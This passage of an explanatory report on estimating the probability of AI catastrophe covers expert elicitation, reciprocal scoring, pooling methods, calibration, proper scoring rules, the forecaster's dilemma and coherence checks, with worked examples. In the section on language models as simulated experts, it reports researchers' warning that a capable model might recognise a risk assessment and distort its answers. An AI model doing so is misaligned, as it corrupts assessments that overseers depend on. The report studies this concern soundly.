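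Before combining experts' ranges, the facilitator has to convert them to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 50 attacks a year, and she is 60% sure that the true number is between 20 and 100. To turn this into a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, and gets 5 to 125. If she had been only 45% sure, the lower end would have been minus 10, and the facilitator would have had to replace it with zero. The adjustment is crude for estimates close to zero, as many estimates of catastrophe are.

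A facilitator using IDEA would probably have caught some of the tournament's misunderstandings. Participants gave inconsistent answers, such as a higher probability of an event by 2030 than by 2050, and a facilitator could have asked about these after reviewing the first round. But the protocol can't make people agree when they understand the question in the same way but start from different priors.

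### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Paying forecasters for accuracy usually encourages careful forecasts. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid if it happened. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 to get around this problem. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group and, once that group has answered, is paid according to how close the prediction was.

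Suppose someone thinks hard about a question and arrives at 2%. She expects the other group to be competent and to have seen much the same evidence, so her best guess of its median is also about 2%. If its members reason the same way about her group, everyone does best by working out the right answer and reporting it. In Karger and colleagues' experiments, on questions with known outcomes, people scored on predicting the other group's median were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy in the usual way.

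The method assumes that forecasters expect the other group to aim at the truth, and that the truth is the easiest target for everyone. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI risk. If everyone has read that experts say 5%, predicting 5% is safe whatever the evidence supports. Someone who is sure that the risk is 30% and that the other group will say 0.4% should predict 0.4%. The tournament avoided part of this problem by collecting people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of others. But it then paid participants for knowing other people's opinions, which gave them no direct financial reason to be right about extinction.

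Among both superforecasters and experts, those who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. The median AI expert estimate for extinction by 2050 was 1.1% overall but 0.08% among the best-scoring fifth. If people who are good at predicting forecasts are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to favour the lower figures. However, superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and the two groups predicted experts' forecasts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight.

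Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. In 2025, the institute asked its new panel what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been closest to the rapid scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability, and the institute corrected its wording. For example, a panellist might think there is a 51% chance that progress will be fast enough for everyone to choose the rapid scenario, and a 49% chance that no one will choose it. Her best answer is 51% if the penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the square of the error, but 100% if it grows in proportion to the error.

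### Language models as experts

Human experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI and a field such as weapons biology. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate experts, as SaferAI did for cyber attacks. They tell each model what kind of expert to simulate, give it the evidence a human panel would see, and ask for an estimate with a range. They can then show it the other simulated experts' answers and let it revise its own.

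At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants were encouraged by studies in which simulated experts' estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers. But a close correlation does not show that estimates are accurate, since estimates that were always ten times too high would correlate perfectly with the truth. Jackson and colleagues say that researchers have yet to check such estimates against real outcomes, and that the human estimates they might use as a standard are uncertain. They also warn of circularity, since a language model would be judging the danger of systems like itself. A more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and distort its answers.

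Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question that AI researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Giving models more time to reason hardly changed their estimates, but it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave.

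The models' close agreement is less impressive than the same agreement among 241 people would be, because the models probably learned much of the content of their answers from the same published estimates. Their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

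Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models are equivalent to about 2 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to fewer than 10. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring the errors requires knowing the true risk. The formula applies to people too, and experts who have read the same book and attended the same meetings may provide far fewer independent opinions than there are experts.

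### Pooling a panel's answers

A panel's answers can be combined in several ways. Suppose five people give 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50% for the same catastrophe. The mean is 12.7% and the median is 3%. For the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 1.7%. The next table shows how each figure changes when one person revises their answer.

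| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 12.7% | 3% | 1.7% |
| The 0.01% becomes one in a million | 12.7% | 3% | 0.7% |
| The 0.01% becomes zero | 12.7% | 3% | 0 |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 20.7% | 3% | 2.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, while the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the lowest. A single answer of zero can make the combined estimate zero regardless of the other answers, and seven people in the tournament answered zero. Anyone using the geometric mean has to remove these answers or replace them with a small positive number, and the number chosen will affect the result.

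The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five is correct but has no idea which. Their probability is then the sum of a fifth of each answer, as with the museum owner who didn't know which lock she had. The mean also gives consistent totals when a panel divides a risk into parts. Suppose one expert gives 1% for a catastrophe through misuse and 9% for one through loss of control, and another gives the reverse. If the two catastrophes can't both happen, each expert's total is 10%. The mean for each part is 5%, which adds up to the same 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.1% for each part and about 6.1% in total.

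The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. If everyone on the panel sees new evidence and agrees on its likelihood ratio, pooling their answers before updating gives the same result as pooling them afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 3 triples everyone's odds, so it triples their geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Updating the original panel's mean of 12.7% by the same ratio gives 30%, but averaging the five people's updated answers gives 22%. The geometric mean of odds is therefore a reasonable way to combine answers from people who have studied the same evidence and weigh it differently, provided that the most extreme answers were carefully considered. It is a poor choice if somebody may have typed 0.0001% to mean "very unlikely".

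The median is the safest summary of what a typical member of a group thinks, and careless or mischievous answers hardly affect it, so it suits reports of large surveys. But if a government's five advisers gave a median estimate of 3%, the median would still be 3% if the two highest answers rose to 99%. If the government relied on the median, it would ignore a warning from two of its five advisers.

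All three methods go wrong if the experts have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two scientists both start from a prior of 1%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that is ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Each now gives about 9%, and any average of their answers is also about 9%. But someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 100 and get about 50%. Forecasters sometimes allow for separate evidence by pushing a pooled estimate away from 50%, which often helps on ordinary questions. Here it would lower the 9% when it should rise. The correction has to move the estimate away from the experts' shared prior, so the organiser needs to know what that prior was and which evidence each expert has seen.

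## What calibration means and how many forecasts it takes to test it

Pooling combines a panel's answers into one number but doesn't show whether that number is accurate. People check most forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened, which takes far more forecasts when the events are rare.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has a formal definition. Let X be the probability a forecaster states, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value x that they use:

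P(Y = 1 given X = x) = x

The usual check for calibration is a reliability diagram, which Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) describe in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. An analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the average forecast there. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. With few forecasts, the diagram depends heavily on the choice of bins. For one summer of daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 or 11 bins gave three very different diagrams. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead let an algorithm choose the bins, on the condition that the estimated frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

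A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Clara says 30% every day. Dev says 60% on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Dev's forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Dev has discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Eva discriminates as well as Dev but is badly calibrated, because she says 90% whenever he says 60%, and 1% whenever he says 10%.

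### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule combines calibration and discrimination in one number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Written as penalties, so that lower is better, they are:

Brier score = (x − y)²

logarithmic score = −ln x if the event happens, −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

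Both scores are strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, this means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe, and a worse one by reporting anything else. For the Brier score, the expected penalty of someone who believes q and reports x is:

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

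Only (x − q)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when x = q. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between x and y, someone who believes 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting zero, so they would have a reason to exaggerate.

These are the average penalties of the three rain forecasters:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
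| Clara | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Dev | 0.150 | 0.464 |
| Eva | 0.191 | 0.675 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues split such an average into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency, as Clara does. To find the other two parts, an analyst recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it. Eva's 90% becomes 60% and her 1% becomes 10%, which are Dev's forecasts. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than Clara's, and miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. Eva's Brier score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.041 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.191.

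Dev ranks first on both scores. Eva ranks above Clara on the Brier score but below her on the logarithmic score, which penalizes Eva heavily for giving a 1% chance of rain on six days when it rained. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so the choice of score should depend on which errors matter.

The choice between the logarithmic and Brier scores makes a large difference for rare events. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If it doesn't happen, the person who said 1% does worse by 0.01 on the logarithmic score and by 0.0001 on the Brier score. If it does happen, the person who said one in a million does worse by 9.2 on the logarithmic score but by only 0.02 on the Brier score. Someone who said zero would get an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success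 could offset.

### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

A forecaster is coherent if their credences obey the rules of probability and change by Bayes' rule. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. In his setting, the forecaster gives a probability each day for an event on the next day, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. Somebody else picks a set of test days. They may use any rule they like, such as "days when the forecast was close to 30%", provided that they decide on each day before knowing its outcome. Then, with probability 1, if the number of test days grows without limit:

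(share of test days on which the event happens) − (average forecast for those days) → 0

The forecast is what the forecaster expects Y to be, given everything known so far. The expected error is therefore zero each day by the forecaster's own credences, whatever the earlier errors were. The errors behave like winnings in a fair game with limited stakes, where a gambler's average winnings per round shrink to zero.

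This is a much stronger property than calibration over the whole record, because the test days can be chosen freely. Suppose someone forecasts rain by Laplace's rule of succession in a place where 30% of days are wet. Their forecasts settle near 30%, so they look calibrated over the whole record. But if rain comes in spells, so that 60% of the days after a wet day are also wet, then on those days the average forecast is about 30% while the frequency of rain is 60%. By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster is certain of passing every such test.

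As with Doob's theorem, the "probability 1" is the forecaster's own, so it is not evidence that they will turn out to be calibrated. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. That person is coherent, and so is certain of being calibrated, but will probably make a wrong forecast within days.

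Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no forecaster can avoid this problem entirely. For any coherent forecaster, there is a possible, though far-fetched, climate in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast. When the forecast is above 50%, the chance is 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 60% of the days given a 10% forecast and on 20% of the days given an 80% forecast, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain. Coherence alone therefore can't guarantee calibration. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 90% and someone who puts it at 0.01% can both be coherent and certain of their own long-run calibration.

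Dawid found his result disturbing because a coherent forecaster must give long-run miscalibration a probability of zero, even though real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a sensible person allows for the possibility. This conflicts with the spirit of Cromwell's rule. Coherent forecasters also can't correct for a poor record. If their 30% forecasts have come true only 20% of the time, they can't lower the next one to 20% for that reason, because their credence of 30% already took the record into account. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own credences as tentatively as they would treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, and replace them if they fail, even though doing so is incoherent. Kadane replied that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about an infinite one. He also doubted that anyone could state in advance how they would respond to every future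 discovery, as the theorem assumes.

The theorem also requires that forecasters learn each outcome before making the next forecast. People usually answer questionnaires about AI all at once, so even a coherent person may not expect to be calibrated. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance of explosive progress in AI by 2035, and that all 50 events on a questionnaire will happen if it comes and none will otherwise. She therefore gives each event 10%, but she expects either 0% or 100% of them to happen, so her 50 answers provide only one test of her judgement.

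### What rare events demand

If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If none does, a statistician would reject the 1% figure at the 5% level, meaning that a result this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if the figure were right. Rejecting 0.1% in the same way takes 3,000 events, and rejecting one in a million takes about 3 million. In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the stated probability.

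These numbers are enough only if none of the events happens. If the true chance is 0.5%, some of them probably will happen, which weakens the evidence against 1%. Telling 1% from 0.5%, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 3,000 events.

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. This gap is wider, so it would take fewer events to judge between the two forecasts. Suppose the panels gave these same two figures for each of 100 independent, comparable events.

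| Events that happen | Probability if 3% is right | Probability if 0.38% is right | Figure favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 68% | 0.38%, by a factor of 14 |
| One | 15% | 26% | 0.38%, by a factor of 1.8 |
| Two | 23% | 4.9% | 3%, by a factor of 4.6 |
| Three or more | 58% | 0.7% | 3%, by a factor of over 80 |

With 100 events, someone who sided with whichever panel the result favoured would be wrong 19% of the time if the experts were right and 6% of the time if the superforecasters were right. That many events would therefore distinguish the two figures fairly well.

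Only one outcome will be observed for the period to 2100. If humanity survives, the experts' figure will have given that outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecasters' figure 99.62%, so the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to 50.7%. It would take about 112 such periods, each with the same risk and none ending in extinction, to favour the superforecasters' figure by a factor of 20.

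### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that even a long record of forecasts wouldn't expose someone who overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast two different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports the true probability of every event. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster must make about a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better average logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

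In their argument, e is the floor, here 0.01. Only a fraction e of the events have a true probability below the floor, and on those G's reports are too high by at most e. Averaged over all events, G's expected penalty exceeds F's by e²/4 on the logarithmic score and e³/3 on the Brier score, or about 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Individual scores vary far more than this, because even F doesn't know which of the uncertain events will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 for both rules. Detecting the difference despite this variance takes on the order of 1/e⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶ with the Brier score.

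These figures are orders of magnitude. With the exact variances, 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.04 for the Brier score, they come to about 2 billion and 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor are right on their own assumptions, and their figure for the logarithmic score is, if anything, too low.

The most important assumption is that F and G forecast different events. F may get a worse score because the events in F's set were harder to predict. Tournaments avoid this by asking everyone the same questions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard test for comparing two forecasters who answered the same questions, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. The test computes the difference between their scores on each event and checks whether the average difference is too large to be luck.

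Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so the figures that follow are an original calculation and not theirs. On 99% of the events, F and G report the same probability, so the difference between their scores is exactly zero. On an event with a true probability p below the floor, G's logarithmic penalty minus F's is:

ln(p/e) if the event happens, which favours G

about e − p if it doesn't, which favours F

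When p is spread evenly between 0 and e, this difference has a mean of e/4 and a variance of about e/4. Over n such events, the total has a mean of n × e/4 and a standard deviation of √(n × e/4). F has a 95% chance of the better score when the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

n × e/4 = 1.645 × √(n × e/4)

n = 1.645² × 4/e ≈ 10.8/e

With a floor e of 1%, this is about 1,100 events. If the questions cover the whole range from 0 to 1, only one in a hundred falls below the floor, so the number rises to 10.8/e², or about 108,000. For the Brier score, the same method gives 8.1/e in the first case and 8.1/e² in the second.

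| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, with any probability | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same events, with any probability | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same events, all with probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The formula assumes that the total difference follows a normal distribution. This approximation is rough in the bottom row, because only about five of the 1,100 events are expected to happen. Calculated without that assumption, F's chance of getting the better logarithmic score is about 93% with 1,100 events and reaches 95% with about 1,400.

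The lower numbers for the Brier score reflect only how often F wins when F is right, so they don't make it the better test. If G's 1% were the true probability of each of these events, G would win more often under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score, for the same number of events. Lerch and colleagues explain the logarithmic score's advantage with a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Among tests with the same rate of false alarms, a test based on the likelihood ratio misses least often, and a difference in total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

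G is also a hard case, because a forecast of 1% is only double the events' average probability of 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about forecasters who overestimate rare events by orders of magnitude, and those are easier to catch. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will occur, which is enough to reject the 1% without comparing it with a perfect forecaster's estimates. Their conclusion that such overestimates are "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. An insurer, a bank or an airline could detect them from its own records of claims, defaults or equipment failures.

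A harder problem is that the result of such a test may not carry over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point too, using the example of an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Someone who is well calibrated on a thousand rare equipment failures has probably learned much from records of earlier failures. There are no such records of AI catastrophes, so the same person's estimates for AI could be ten times too high or too low, and the equipment test wouldn't show it.

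Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upwards. They argue that because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of zero so heavily, unsure forecasters should report the upper end of their range. But as they acknowledge in a note, the best report under any strictly proper score is the mean. Someone who thinks an event's chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. This looks like erring on the high side, since it is half the upper figure and 5,000 times the lower one. But it is also the probability they should act on, just as the painting's owner had to insure it at the mean risk.

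More data may not help in testing forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in the next pandemic. Waghmare and Ziegel report a theorem by Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb on the tails of such forecasts, meaning the probabilities they give to the most extreme outcomes. Under weak conditions on the score, for any true distribution there is another with a very different tail and an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. A forecaster could therefore score almost perfectly on pandemic deaths and still be badly wrong about how quickly the probability falls beyond a billion deaths. Forecasters could be asked separately whether deaths will exceed a billion, but testing their answers to that yes-or-no question takes as many events as testing forecasts of any other rare event.

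### Judging only the disasters that happened

All these tests use every forecast, whether or not the event happened. In public, people tend to look back at forecasts only after a disaster, to ask who predicted it. Forecasters judged this way do best by predicting disaster every time, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible disasters happen. A careful forecaster gave each one a probability of 1%, and an alarmist gave each one 90%. On the 10 that happened, the careful forecaster's average logarithmic penalty is 4.6 and the alarmist's is 0.1. On all 1,000, the careful forecaster's average is 0.06 and the alarmist's is 2.3.

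Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, each a number that forecasters could only partly predict. The "perfect" forecaster used everything that could be known in advance. The "unconditional" forecaster always gave the long-run distribution. The "extremist" had the same information as the perfect forecaster but shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

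| Forecaster | Logarithmic score, all outcomes | Logarithmic score, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist does by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. This effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made them easy to predict, the perfect forecaster did best on the extreme outcomes too.

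They found the same reversal in forecasts of the American economy from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best record on growth over all quarters did worse than a simpler model on the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth. When they looked only at the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

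It is a mistake to test calibration on cases chosen by their outcomes. Cases can safely be chosen by their forecasts, for example by checking all the events to which someone gave 1%. Dawid's theorem has the same restriction, because each test day must be picked before its outcome is known. Otherwise someone could pick only the days when it rained, and every forecaster who gave less than a 100% chance of rain on those days would look miscalibrated.

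Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody checks a forecast of disaster unless the disaster happens, and then the forecaster gets the credit. Forecasters can also be punished for failing to warn. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public, although Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Correctly predicting an extreme outcome can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists and found that those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Philip Tetlock found that the experts who got the most media attention were less accurate.

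The dilemma applies to AI incidents that people survive and can look back on. Someone who predicted the break-ins of summer 2026 may deserve credit, but judging how much requires a list of all their predictions, including those that didn't come true. For human extinction, the bias instead favors forecasters who gave low probabilities. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to credit those who predicted it, so anyone who checks the forecasts will find that it hasn't happened and that a forecast of zero has a perfect score.

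Statisticians have designed proper scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes, and in the simulation these scores ranked the perfect forecaster first again. But Lerch and colleagues found that such scores fail when the weight falls only on outcomes more extreme than any yet observed. The score then depends entirely on the forecasts, and the forecaster who gives the extreme outcomes the lowest probability gets the best score. Until AI causes a catastrophe, any score that puts weight only on catastrophes will favour the lowest estimate, whether or not it is right.

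## Checking estimates that cannot yet be resolved

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but people can test the forecasters and their reasoning. They can check how well the forecasters did on questions with known answers, whether their probabilities are consistent with one another, and how they revise those probabilities. They can also compare past engineering estimates of small probabilities with the accidents that followed, and ask forecasters who disagree which events in the next few years would change their minds.

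### Tournament questions with known answers

The 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
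| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Each result, taken alone, favours the experts' forecasts by a factor of between 2 and 4. All four results depended on the same advances in language models, so they are not independent, and together they are much weaker evidence than the factor of about 65 obtained by multiplying them.

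On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress, and the experts overestimated it by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their more accurate AI forecasts don't show that they were better at forecasting technology in general.

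The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though it did not beat the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't happen. The no-change rule's success with slow-moving quantities is no reason to believe that AI will never cause a catastrophe, which the rule would also predict.

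The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had given consistently higher or lower estimates, that would have been some reason to trust their side. The results so far give no reason to prefer the forecasters on either side, though with only 38 questions, luck affects each person's accuracy score, which would hide a weak relationship.

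The AI results show that both groups misjudged how fast AI would progress. How much this should change a forecaster's estimate of harm depends on how she arrived at it. Suppose a superforecaster gave rapid AI progress a 10% chance, and put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 2% with rapid progress and 0.2% without it. Her overall estimate would be 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median. If the AI results raise her probability of rapid progress to 50%, her estimate rises to 1.1%. Even if she becomes certain of rapid progress, it rises only to 2%, below the experts' median of 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and scores on mathematics problems provide little evidence about that.

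### Forecasts of AI progress since then

Experts have continued to underestimate some kinds of progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, when several earlier models had each solved one. With so few problems, two fewer solutions would have lowered the score to 20%, so the miss looks larger than it was.

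In April and May 2026, the panel forecast a different measure, published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts could still turn out to be right, but AI had already made most of the progress they predicted, with more than seven months of the year left.

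Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group that did better, 421 people recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Their median forecasts of AI scores at the end of 2025 were almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research and a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their forecasts were somewhat too high for one programming test and too low for a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion in annual revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

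Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their good forecasts don't show that this view is right, because those who expected such AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, despite very different beliefs about the future. The forecasters were also predicting only about a year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to predict nearly three years ahead.

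In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares published forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments those executives expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd includes his own forecasts from March 2025, which also underestimated progress, even though critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

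Anyone who gave a low estimate of risk because they expected slow progress should raise it in light of this evidence. Someone who already expected rapid progress but thinks companies will keep control of powerful systems has learned little from it.

### Do the numbers fit together?

A set of probabilities can contain an error that anyone can find without knowing the future. Suppose Ravi answers these questions about human extinction caused by AI.

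| Question | Ravi's answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 4% |
| Extinction by 2050 through loss of control of AI | 5% |
| AGI by 2050 | 60% |
| Extinction by 2050 if AGI arrives by then | 10% |
| Extinction by 2050 if AGI doesn't arrive by then | 0.5% |
| Extinction between 2050 and 2100 if it hasn't happened by 2050 | 1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 10% |

None of Ravi's answers looks strange on its own, but they can't all be right. Loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. His conditional answers imply that the risk by 2050 is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 6.2%, but he said 4%. A 4% risk by 2050, and a 1% risk from then to 2100 if humanity survives, give a total of 4% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 5%, by 2100, but he said 10%.

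Ravi could raise his first answer to 6.2%, which fixes the first two problems, and then raise the 1% to about 4%. Or he could keep the first answer, lower the risk with AGI to 6.3% and the risk from loss of control to 3%, and accept 5% by 2100. Both sets of answers are coherent, but the risk by 2100 is twice as high in one as in the other. Coherence tests can show Ravi that at least one of his answers is wrong, but not which one. Passing the tests doesn't show that his answers are accurate either, since someone who answered zero to every question about extinction would also pass.

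In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote ten such tests and used them on language models that make forecasts. One checks whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and others check whether conditional probabilities combine correctly. The researchers measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

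Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The trader can move each price, and earns ln(new price / old price) dollars on a statement that turns out to be true. For a false statement, the formula uses 100% minus each price. Moving the two prices to about 45% and 55% earns the trader about one cent whether or not the event happens. If the model gives the event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

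−2 × ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. This threshold works for ordinary questions but is very lenient for small probabilities. By the same formula, a forecaster who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance and survival a 99% chance would just pass, even though the survival answer implies a 1% risk of extinction, 10,000 times higher than the forecaster's direct estimate. A test of catastrophe estimates needs to compare the ratio between the two implied risks as well.

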